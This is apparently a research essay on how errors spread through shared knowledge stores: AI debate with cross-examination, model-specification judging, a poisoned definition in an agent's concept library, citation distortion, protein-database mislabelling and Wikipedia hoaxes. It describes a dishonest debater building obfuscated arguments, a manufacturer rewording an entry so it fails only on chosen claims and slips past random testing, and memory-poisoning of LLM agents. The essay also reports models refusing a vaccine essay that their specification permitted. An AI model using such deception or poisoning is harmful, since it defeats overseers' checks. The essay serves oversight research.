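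The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was challenged after it was saved, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says that "between" excludes the lower end, the opponent challenges the second claim about primes. If it says that both ends count, the opponent challenges the addition. If copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

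In theory, cross-examination is a large gain. With a judge who can do only a modest amount of work, the original form of debate could handle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. There is much less practical evidence. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team let debates go back to an earlier round and relied on the players' good faith. The team thought the method helped in several examples, which is weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

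Even with cross-examination, a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example that starts with a very large number, which a standard test shows is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but finding out which could require factoring the number, which may be far beyond both debaters. Every word in these claims is clear, so asking what the debater means does not help. Barnes and Christiano could construct such "obfuscated arguments" for all the physics questions they had been studying, and believed that the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

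*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes progress on this problem by having the second debater estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. An honest debater can then win without much more computation than the opponent uses, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Ambiguity still needs separate handling. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment in which each debater was assigned a specific statement to defend, so that debaters could not exploit loose wording.

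Only part of the remedy works in a tree of reasoning calls. A system can save a copy of a model call and ask it whether it counted publications or trials. But in a debate, one party switches meanings and an opponent wants to expose the switch, whereas each call in the drug review keeps to one meaning and would answer every question consistently. The conflict appears only if the overseer arranges for both calls to be questioned and their answers compared.

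### One rulebook, several readings

AI companies already write texts that many models use. A model specification, or "constitution", sets out in ordinary language how a company's models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values and collected answers from twelve models. They then gave OpenAI's specification to three models from different companies and had them judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it.

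Each pair of the three judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification and few from oversight.

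Disagreement among the models that answered the requests was also linked to compliance failures. All five OpenAI models failed the compliance check on 9.7% of the requests where answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. These figures use a majority vote of the judges. If one judge's objection is enough, the first figure rises to 49.4%, so the measured rate depends heavily on how the judges' disagreements are settled. The requests were designed to create conflicts, and ordinary ones would presumably cause far fewer.

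Checking only for disagreement between models can miss violations of the specification that they all share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested single rules, which are closer to library entries. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and had five models judge whether answers in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. They then had a model reword five of the most disputed rules, and disagreement among simulated readers fell to nearly zero.

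But rewording can change what a rule requires. One version of a rule on torture says that a response must "discourage and oppose" it, while another says only that a response must not promote or condone it. A neutral description of torture would break the first version and satisfy the second. Most of the human reviewers did not think the chosen rewordings changed the meaning substantially, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a reworded rule means what its writer intended. In the drug review, the easiest way to stop calls disagreeing about "source" is to write "two publications with no author in common". Every call will read that the same way, but this definition counts copies as separate sources.

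### Why copies can hide an ambiguity

When readers disagree about what an entry means, an overseer has reason to check its wording. Copies of one model give less warning because they tend to interpret the entry the same way. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, asked models which of two responses a written principle favoured. Different models agreed about 73% of the time, and repeated runs of one model agreed about 81% of the time. Copies therefore disagreed fairly often, and using different models gave only a modest advantage.

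The advantage of using different models can be much larger for an entry with two stable readings. Suppose half of all models habitually take "source" to mean a publication and half take it to mean a trial, and each departs from its habit 10% of the time. Five copies of one model will all agree about 59% of the time, while five different models will all agree only about 6% of the time. The 6% figure optimistically assumes that the models' habits are unrelated, but models from different companies share many errors.

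*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar effect when a judge asks a language model for the "ordinary meaning" of a disputed legal term. The model's answer can look like a fact about the language and hide the rival readings that caused the dispute. Agreement among several copies of the model would make this worse.

Asking a model directly whether an entry is ambiguous does not seem to be a reliable substitute for having several readers apply it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving varied readers concrete cases and measuring how much their verdicts differ. If a share x of readers say a rule permits a case, the score for that case is 4x(1 − x). This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when one reader in ten dissents and 1 when readers split evenly. The rule's overall score is the average across cases.

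Dong and colleagues tested the idea on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus disputes. Scores from simulated readers had only a moderate rank correlation (0.48) with scores from human readers, but direct ratings by a model did worse. In a second set of policies, half were designed to make readers agree and half to make them disagree. Models that rated ambiguity directly ranked these policies in nearly the reverse order. Because the researchers built this set to expose that weakness, the result shows that direct ratings can fail badly, but not how often they do.

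A test like this needs pairs like the review article and the textbook chapter, where the two meanings lead to different answers. If every publication in the test reports its own trial, readers who count publications and readers who count trials will give identical answers, and the drug review's entry will score 0. The test also needs to present the entry in each kind of question that uses it, because the wording of a question can push all readers towards the same meaning. Even then, it would miss conflicts between entries, like the one in the missile experiment's specification.

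### When someone wants the entry to be wrong

None of these methods does much against a manipulated entry with clear wording. When the manufacturer changes "no data in common" to "no author in common", the new text is, if anything, less ambiguous than the old, so different models will interpret it the same way.

The shared library also makes manipulation more worthwhile, because one change to the entry reaches every call that looks it up, as a hoax in Wikipedia can reach every later reader. Without the library, someone would have to influence each call separately. A reviewer may well approve the change, because the new rule is quick to apply and gives the right answer in most cases.

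A manipulator can choose wording that fails only on the claims that matter to them, whereas an honest mistake could affect any claim. (Christiano's idea of security amplification, which aims to make a system's bad inputs harder to find, addresses the same sort of adversary.) Suppose the altered definition gives a wrong answer on one claim in a thousand. A test on 300 randomly chosen claims would miss the problem about 74% of the time, and the entry would still be 99.9% accurate. If the affected claim is the one about the manufacturer's own drug and the liver, the accuracy rate is very little help in judging the harm. The error rates that researchers measure for honest mistakes are therefore a poor guide to what a manipulated entry can do.

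*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews protections for AI agents that keep notes between sessions. It divides the life of a stored note into six stages, each of which can be protected. The right-hand column applies these stages to the drug review.

| Stage | Possible protection | In the drug review's library |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Check who is making the change and whether they may | Nobody with a stake in a drug edits the definition of "confirmed" |
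| Storing | Keep the source, versions and a log of changes | A reviewer can see that "data" became "author", when, and at whose request |
| Retrieving | Compare related entries and filter out suspect ones | The system notices that the entry conflicts with a guideline on duplicate reports |
| Using | Limit what doubtful text can lead a system to do | A verdict of "safe" needs a fresh check if it rests on a recently edited entry |
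| Sharing | Check again when a private note becomes a shared one | One worker's rule of thumb does not become everyone's definition automatically |
| Forgetting and rolling back | Trace and remove bad text, or restore an earlier state | The library returns to "no data in common" |

Researchers have focused most on retrieval so far. A concept library may have an advantage at the writing stage because it changes much less often than an agent's notes. A person could plausibly approve every edit to a few hundred definitions, which would be impractical for notes that grow with every conversation.

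Lin and colleagues also set out five requirements for a well-governed memory: authorised writing, visible origins, access limited to those entitled to it, the ability to restore earlier states, and verifiable deletion. These would make it much easier to find out who changed an entry and to undo the change, but they do not establish that an entry is correct. An authorised editor can make a harmful change, and a program that summarises notes can turn a tentative remark into an apparent fact even if nobody has tampered with it.

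Screening the text itself also has limits. The survey describes work in which plainly worded false statements passed a content filter. Giving less weight to statements from untrusted sources restored some of the lost accuracy, but stronger penalties could exclude legitimate evidence. The drug review would face this trade-off with the manufacturer, which has an interest in the verdict but may be the only party that knows which of its reports describe the same trial.

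## How repetition gives a false claim authority: citations and biological databases

Scientists can mistake copies of a claim for confirmation of it, even when no faulty definition misleads them. A claim that appears in many papers looks well supported, and few readers trace it back to the original experiment. Protein databases have a similar problem on a much larger scale, because programs fill in most entries by copying from other entries.

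### One claim in 242 papers

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many papers state that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected statements of this belief from English-language medical papers up to October 2007, and the citations given for them. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

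Very few of these papers contained relevant experiments. Greenberg compared ten that did. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres and seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. Two more of the six came from the laboratory that had published the supportive papers, and found that two of the molecules in question also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

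Under the drug review's entry, the claim about β amyloid counts as independently confirmed because many papers with no author in common state it. It would not count as confirmed under a rule that considered only supportive experiments from separate laboratories.

### How the claim gained authority

Greenberg named several ways in which citation had distorted the evidence:

| Distortion | What happens | In the β amyloid papers |
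|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Authors ignore papers that conflict with the claim | The four supportive data papers received 94% of 214 citations, and the six critical ones received 6% |
| Citation diversion | Authors cite a paper but change its meaning | One study found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the others, and three papers cited it as confirmation |
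| Citation transmutation | A hypothesis turns into a fact as authors cite it | A suggestion that deposits "may represent early changes" became a statement that they come before other damage |
| Dead-end citation | The cited paper contains nothing on the point | This was true of nine of the 37 citations for the claim that β amyloid comes first |
| Amplification | Authors support the claim by citing papers with no data on it | Most chains of citation ran through a few review articles |

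The bias seems to have been against unwelcome results rather than particular people. The laboratory behind the supportive papers never cited one of its own critical papers on β amyloid, although it cited other experimental papers on the subject 104 times.

Some of this may have been unintentional. Authors have little reason to keep writing about something they failed to find, so negative results tend to drop out of the discussion. No review article mentioned the critical data, and many later authors may never have heard of them. Greenberg suggests that the result was an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over their own separate information. The same behaviour helped researchers get funding. Of nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and agreed to release, eight contained biased citation or invented support.

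Greenberg tested how much the bias mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. In the real network, a ranking method like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages had picked out only papers that favoured the claim. In the simulated network, it also picked out five of the six critical papers.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim is true. The study also covers a single belief, chosen for its importance to patients, so it can't show how common such networks are. Sorting statements into hypothesis and fact takes judgement. A second investigator checked the extraction of text and citations for only 17% of the papers, though these included all those with primary data. The counts of who cited which experiments are the strongest part of the case because they depend much less on interpretation.

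### Why so many paths lead to so few experiments

A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations in the network grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical findings had 28 paths.

Citation paths multiply because each new paper extends every path behind the papers it cites. Suppose three reviews cite one drug trial, three textbook chapters each cite all three reviews, and three guidelines each cite all three chapters. There are then 21 citations and 39 paths back to the trial: three from the reviews, nine from the chapters and 27 from the guidelines. Three more papers that each cite all the guidelines would add only nine citations but 81 paths, and the evidence would still be one trial.

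Over ten years, the three citations that misread the five-patient study gave rise to 7,848 supportive paths. This number is a poor measure of belief, since it can grow enormously without anyone new coming to believe the claim. But it gives a sense of what a reader faces when trying to trace the claim back from a recent paper.

That reader would have less to check than the total suggests, because 63% of all paths ran through one review article and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group. Checking those four against the original experiments would have revealed most of the problem. Because so many paths ran through them, the reviews were also influential in directing readers towards the supportive experiments and away from the critical ones.

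### Labels that programs copy

Biologists can read a protein's sequence far more quickly than they can find out what the protein does. When a new sequence enters a public database, a program usually looks for similar sequences and copies their functional label. This often works because related proteins often do related things. But the program may copy a label that another program assigned earlier, a practice biologists call transitive annotation.

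*Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how few labels rest directly on experiments. In 2017, the UniProt database contained about 214,000 proteins with an enzyme number, a code for the reaction that an enzyme speeds up. Experiments supported about 7,000 of these labels, or roughly 3%. Automatic labelling has since grown. According to *UniProt*, the database's own report for 2025, one addition to a labelling system produced 9,141 new rules and almost 120 million new predictions.

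Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced a wrong label from its origin. Two enzymes break down the compound ureidoglycolate, one releasing ammonia and the other urea. Researchers studying yeast had found a gene for the urea-releasing enzyme and called it "ureidoglycolate hydrolase". In 1992, the international commission that names enzymes gave the same name to the ammonia-releasing enzyme, which other researchers had found in soybeans.

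The paper that reported the yeast gene's sequence gave neither the reaction nor the enzyme number, so a database curator had to fill them in. The yeast entry appeared in October 1993 in Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts review by hand, with the enzyme number for a reaction that releases ammonia. Programs then copied the label to thousands of related genes.

Researchers later studied a related gene in the bacterium *E. coli*, but their test measured a product that both reactions share, so it could not have exposed the mistake. Another team worked out the bacterial protein's three-dimensional structure and printed the reaction that the databases gave for it. The databases then used that paper as evidence for the label. (Wikipedia articles can acquire sources in the same circular way.)

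The error lasted about twenty years, even though several papers had described the enzyme correctly and one team had demonstrated its real activity. Nobody had submitted a corrected sequence record to the databases. Percudani and colleagues confirmed that the bacterial protein releases urea, and noted that a study of a dangerous fungus had interpreted its results using the wrong reaction. They also found that one database, MetaCyc, had both enzymes right, which suggests that a curator who read the original papers closely could avoid the error.

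This error began as an ambiguous name and became a wrong entry when someone had to choose a meaning and chose the wrong one. The entry gave only that meaning, so its readers saw no ambiguity to disagree about.

### How copying errors accumulate

Walter Gilks and colleagues modelled this process mathematically in 2002. As Muralidharan, Fox and Pop (2024) explain in *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers*, their model assumed that each new sequence receives the label of the closest sequence already in the database. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) extended the analysis to databases arranged in levels. They called the spread of mistakes along chains of copies "percolation".

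A simpler calculation shows why chains matter. Suppose a database starts with n₀ correct labels. Each new sequence copies its label from an existing entry chosen at random, and a correct label turns out to be wrong for the new protein with probability e. Wrong labels stay wrong when copied, and nobody corrects anything. A label that is k copying steps from an experiment is then right with probability

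(1 − e)^k

When the database has grown to N entries, the average label is about ln(N/n₀) steps from an experiment, and the expected share of correct labels is about

(n₀/N)^e

| Growth of the database | Average copying steps | Labels correct if e = 1% | Labels correct if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 98% | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 93% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 13.8 | 87% | 50% |

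If e is 5%, the copying program would be 95% accurate when tested on entries with correct sources, but after the database grew a thousandfold, 29% of its labels would be wrong. If every new sequence copied its label directly from an entry with experimental support, the error rate would stay at about 5% however large the database became. UniProt's UniRule system works roughly this way, transferring experimentally verified labels to unstudied proteins. However, the nearest experimentally tested protein may be only distantly related, which makes each copy less reliable.

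Real programs choose similar sequences rather than random ones, so mistakes probably collect in particular families of proteins. Database growth may also do more damage than this calculation implies. *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* refers to an analysis suggesting that errors may spread exponentially as databases grow.

### How many labels are wrong

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured the errors directly in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, using 37 families of enzymes that biologists already understood well. They examined 7,255 sequences labelled as members of these families in four databases. They counted a label as wrong if the sequence lacked the patterns of its supposed family or wider superfamily, lacked parts that the reaction needs, or matched the family too weakly.

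Swiss-Prot had error rates close to zero for most families. In the three databases that relied mainly on automatic labels, the average error rate ranged from about 5% to 63% across the six superfamilies. In ten of the 37 families, the error rate exceeded 80% in at least one database. About 85% of the wrong labels in GenBank NR, the largest database examined, were too specific for the evidence. For instance, the evidence might support placing a protein in a broad group but not naming the exact reaction it catalyzes.

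The share of sequences submitted to NR that had wrong labels rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels and found that 96% were unchanged and only three had been corrected.

Their method seems to have been sound, since it had correctly classified 26 of the 27 sequences that other researchers later tested in the laboratory. But the families were harder than average to label, because each has close relatives that carry out different reactions, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for protein databases as a whole.

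Newer work on a single class of enzymes found an even higher rate. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 representative sequences in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the class might have the wrong label. A newer program, described in *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, did not assign the expected label to 86% of the sequences from the same class in the 2017 data or 90% of those in the 2019 data. A program's disagreement is weaker evidence than a laboratory test, but both results cast doubt on most of the labels in this class.

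Human review helps a great deal, though how much depends on what reviewers check. *Curation Accuracy of Model Organism Databases* reports ten errors among 633 facts that curators had entered by hand in two databases, or 1.6%. An entry counted as correct if the cited paper contained the fact. An entry that gave the wrong reaction for the *E. coli* enzyme and cited the structure paper, which had copied that reaction from a database, would have passed.

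Curators can also rely on similarity when they assign labels. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated that 49% of the similarity-based labels in a curated database were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the others. They made these estimates by adding errors at known rates and measuring how much the results deteriorated. This suggests that a person's approval of an entry in a concept library means little unless we know whether they checked the evidence or relied on the entry's resemblance to another.

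### Copies without a record of their origin

It is rarely possible to tell that a mistaken label was copied, because a correctly spelled one shows no sign of copying. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found an exception in 99 protein entries that all contained the misspelling "Putaitve". Independent curators would hardly have made the same typing error so often, so the misspelling showed that programs had copied the text.

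*Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013) describes an attempt to reconstruct the missing history of sentences in UniProt by treating the first entry in which a sentence appears as its source. This is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong if the sentence came from another database, and some sentences seem to originate in two or more entries at once.

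Without a record of where each label came from, a reader cannot tell repetition from confirmation. Schnoes and colleagues found a bacterial protein labelled "mandelate racemase" that almost certainly carries out a different reaction. Eleven very similar sequences had the same label, probably because the error had spread. If the twelve labels came from separate investigations, each with a 40% chance of error, all twelve would be wrong about once in 60,000 times. If eleven were copied from the twelfth, all twelve would be wrong 40% of the time. Counting two sources in the drug review was the same mistake of treating repetition as confirmation.

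The missing record also makes errors hard to undo, because someone who corrects the original label can't find the entries that copied it. Errors in NR are harder still to correct because it is partly an archive of researchers' submissions, and its staff generally can't change a submitter's label. Pop and colleagues add that marking a label as "computed" is not enough, because the database must also store which data the computation used for a later correction to reach that label.

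Pop and colleagues nevertheless think that database errors have done limited damage to computational biology. Mistakes may cancel out or disappear in the volume of good data, and careful researchers run further experiments before relying on a label. The last explanation is the most convincing, because copied mistakes all point in the same direction and are therefore less likely to cancel than independent ones. Follow-up experiments do catch copied mistakes, at some expense, but the short reasoning calls in a drug review cannot include such experiments.

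Errors can also spread through machine learning, when a model learns from labels that a model produced. Muralidharan and colleagues studied a widely used program that identifies bacteria from their genes. They added one sequence to the program's training data, with the label the program itself had given it, and retrained the program. Of 1,811 sequences it had assigned to one group of bacteria, it now assigned 1,596 to another. This was a striking case chosen to illustrate the effect; across 995 such experiments, one added sequence changed an average of about 230 labels out of roughly 112,000. Nobody looking at the changed labels could have traced them to a particular source, because retraining had merged the new example into the program's general statistics.

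Language models may also make a wrong label harder to recognise. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) reports that its model's most common serious error was a fluent, consistent description of an entirely different protein. Only an expert or an independent method could tell such a description from a good one. The model also added details about mechanisms and partner molecules that were not in the reference entries, apparently because it had learned from its training examples to write specific-sounding descriptions.

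## False statements in Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets nearly every reader correct errors, which most users of protein databases cannot do, and it keeps a public record of each change. This makes it the largest test of whether many readers can keep a shared store accurate. Readers remove most blatant fabrications within hours, but false statements that remain after a day may well stay for months.

### How long hoaxes last

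*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examines 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, volunteers called patrollers have checked new articles, usually within an hour of creation. The table shows how soon after this check someone flagged the hoax.

| Time since the patroller's check | Hoaxes flagged by then |
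|---|---|
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | 99% |

Half of the hoaxes that survived the first day lasted at least another month, and 18% lasted at least another year. This is partly because editors remove the clumsy ones first. Another reason is that patrol is the only time someone is sure to read a new article with suspicion. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a hoax may last because its patroller was careless and few people read it afterwards.

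These figures are probably too favourable, because they include only hoaxes that someone found. They also leave out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, which Wikipedia has no systematic way of marking. A faulty library entry is more like such a statement than like a hoax article.

Most hoaxes had few readers. Those that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, though 1% had 100 or more, and 24 had over 10,000 views in total. In five months of server logs, the average hoax had about one incoming link that people followed, and 7% had five or more. Hoaxes with more daily readers disappeared only slightly sooner (rank correlation −0.23). Formal review could also miss a hoax, as when an article about an invented "Bicholim conflict" held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

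### What the survivors had in common

Kumar and colleagues classed 301 hoaxes as successful because each lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that patrollers caught and with real articles created on the same days.

| | Caught by patrollers | Successful hoaxes | Real articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 105 | 134 | 71 |
| Average share of plain text, without links or formatting | 92% | 71% | 58% |
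| Median links to other articles | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Title already appeared in another article | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Creator had registered within the past hour | 60% | 25% | 3% |

The finding about length may not hold generally. In *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023) compared each hoax in a smaller set with the other articles created on the same day, and found that most of the hoaxes were about as long or slightly shorter. Both studies found that hoaxes had fewer links to outside websites.

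Some hoaxers seem to have mentioned their subject in other articles before creating the hoax. For 24% of successful hoaxes, the first mention in another article appeared less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5% for real articles. Unregistered users wrote 45% of these first mentions, compared with 19% for real articles. On the Chinese Wikipedia, a writer known as Zhemao produced more than 200 connected articles of invented medieval Russian history between 2012 and 2022, so a reader who checked one against another would have found support for it.

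Kumar and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise a hoax from its text. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with real articles that looked similar and asked paid raters, who could not search the web, which article in each pair was false. The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to trust articles that were longer and had more links. A classifier was right 86% of the time because it could also use the creator's editing history, earlier mentions of the title and the links among related articles. When it could use only the article's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, as expected for pairs chosen to look alike.

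The raters were in much the same position as a reasoning call that sees an entry but not where it came from. The classifier later found an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, that had lasted six years and 11 months.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure correction more directly by adding false statements themselves. The professor Alexander Halavais added several obscure ones, including a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Halavais expected them to last, but according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), volunteers removed them all within three hours. However, an editor who finds one false statement can look up the same user's other edits, so the volunteers may not have found each one independently.

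The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to make false edits harder to trace. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), Magnus added invented details to articles about philosophers and watched them for 48 hours. The raw data in *Fibs in Wikipedia* list 36 false claims. Editors removed 15, marked three as needing a source and left 18 alone. They removed 14 and marked one in the first eight hours, but removed only one more and marked two in the next 40.

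Six of the 15 removals came in two batches of three, each made by a single editor. Corrections took about twice as long in less prominent articles (Anderson 2008, *48 Hours on Wikipedia*).

A claim that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard lasted two minutes. Claims that Kant had written much-admired poetry and that Hume had wrestled with local sportsmen were still in place when the test ended. About four hours later, a vandal filled part of the Hume article with obscenities. The editor who removed them noticed the wrestling claim and marked it two minutes later. Editors didn't need special expertise to doubt the claim, but they did need a reason to look at that part of the article.

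This was a small study of trivial details. Wikipedia has changed a good deal since 2007, but *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the study and found "surprisingly similar" results.

### The man who did not invent the toaster

On 6 February 2012, a lecturer at the University of Surrey warned a class not to use Wikipedia as a source. As an example, the lecturer said that a friend had edited the article on toasters to name him as their inventor. Students then changed the article to say that Alan MacMasters, a classmate, had invented the electric toaster in 1893. In February 2013, one of the students created a separate article about the fictional Victorian inventor and added further details over the following years. Several newspapers and organisations repeated the story.

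In July 2022, a teenage reader said on Reddit that the portrait of MacMasters looked digitally edited. Editors then investigated and exposed the hoax, more than ten years after the first edit. The newspapers that repeated the story had made it look better supported.

### How a false claim acquires a source

A repeated claim can return to Wikipedia as evidence for itself. Editors call this "citogenesis", and Inverse reports that Wikipedia keeps a list of cases. One concerns the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. According to Wikipedia, it went roughly as follows:

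1. In July 2008, a 17-year-old student added a private joke to the article, saying that coatis were also known as "Brazilian aardvarks". The name was invented.
2. Hundreds of websites, several newspapers and a few books from university presses repeated the name.
3. An editor cited one of the newspapers in the Wikipedia article as a source for the name.
4. Anyone who followed the footnote now found a newspaper that said what the article said.

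The name stayed in the article for six years. Before step 3, a careful editor could have deleted it because it had no source. Afterwards, it met the rule that a cited source must contain the claim. It would also count as independently confirmed under the drug review's entry, because the student and the journalist are different people. One newspaper was enough to make the name look well supported, compared with the dozens of papers it took to make a weak claim look strong in Greenberg's citation network.

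An editor can use Wikipedia's records to find when a phrase first appeared in an article, then check whether the supposed source is older. If every source is more recent, the claim may well have started on Wikipedia. This check takes more work than reading the footnote, and an editor has to suspect the claim first.

A false name can also persist because people adopt it. Once enough people call coatis Brazilian aardvarks, it starts to become true that they are "also known as" Brazilian aardvarks. Definitions in a concept library could shift in the same way if later entries adopted a mistaken usage and then served as evidence that it was standard.

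### What the defences prevent and what they cost

Editors can put an article on a watchlist, which shows them every later change to it. Watchlists direct attention to articles that editors already care about, which may be one reason errors lasted longer in the less prominent articles Magnus studied.

Programs also undo obvious vandalism automatically. In 2011, one of the busiest, ClueBot NG, went offline four times. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that bad edits took almost twice as long to disappear during these outages. People did eventually undo them, so the program mostly saved time. It would probably have been little use against the false statement about Kant's poetry, which reads like an ordinary sentence.

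A stronger defence is to hold back edits by new or unregistered users until an experienced editor approves them. English Wikipedia does this for selected articles and calls it "pending changes", while some other language editions use it much more widely. The Signpost (2023), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, describes a study of 17 language editions in which the system hid most poor edits from readers and had at most a moderate effect on how much people contributed. The study concluded that the usual concerns about discouraging newcomers and creating extra work "may be overstated". This is encouraging for a concept library, which has far fewer edits to approve, although an approver who judges edits by their plausibility will let plausible errors through.

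Suspicion can also do harm. Kumar and colleagues found 960 real articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes, often because the articles had little formatting and few links. New contributors may not return if their honest work is threatened with deletion.

Wikipedia's rules about sources let an editor remove an unsupported claim without knowing whether it is false, but they can also protect an established error. ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia, Truth, Verifiability And ‘Undue Weight’* describes how the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse found a serious mistake in an article on his own field. He corrected it and cited the primary sources, and other editors undid his changes within minutes. Wikipedia gives each view space in proportion to its support in published sources, so a new finding has to wait until other writers accept it. That rule, applied to the papers on β amyloid, would have favoured the popular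 claim over the critical experiments.

A citation can also become unreliable after an editor has checked it, because the journal may later retract the paper. Retraction Watch reports that Wikipedia articles often go on citing retracted papers for years. The editor who added the citation may never hear of the retraction.

### Text written by machines

Chatbots have made it much more common for articles to cite a real source for a claim that the source does not contain. Brooks et al. (2024) set detectors to flag 1% of older English articles as machine-written, and the same settings flagged more than 5% of new ones.

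*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026 by Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, describes a check of 3,078 new articles written by its participants. A detector called Pangram flagged 178 as AI-generated. More than two-thirds of these cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information attributed to them. Only 7% cited invented sources, the problem staff had expected. The review took about half the staff a month, probably far longer than the writers had spent on the articles.

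Editors can easily notice a footnote that leads nowhere, but when a footnote cites a suitable book, they have to read the book to find out that it doesn't support the statement. In *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Wiki Education's Sage Ross explains that editors used to judge strangers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Chatbots produce such writing for anyone, including people who want to promote a product.

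In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots, with exceptions for translation and light copy-editing. *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) reports a similar rule on the Ukrainian edition from May. According to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a detector's score alone is not enough for an article's speedy deletion, because people sometimes write like machines and detectors make mistakes, so someone still has to check the article's sources.

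Wiki Education leaves much of the checking to the writer. Its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to quote the passage that supports each claim. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of students' contributions has fallen to just above 10% since its peak in spring 2025. The fall probably reflects a change in behaviour, though some students may have learned to evade the detector. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure what the detector misses.

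The French outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia has more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. If one of these sites repeats a claim from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the site for that claim, the citation is circular, as in the coati case, but no journalist is involved.

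Language models can also help find errors. For a month from October 2025, one editor asked ChatGPT each day to find a mistake in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page. The editor accepted at least one of the mistakes it reported in 28 of the 31 articles, even though featured articles have passed the site's most demanding review. The editor did not report the number of false alarms.

### Does a reasoning call have what an editor has?

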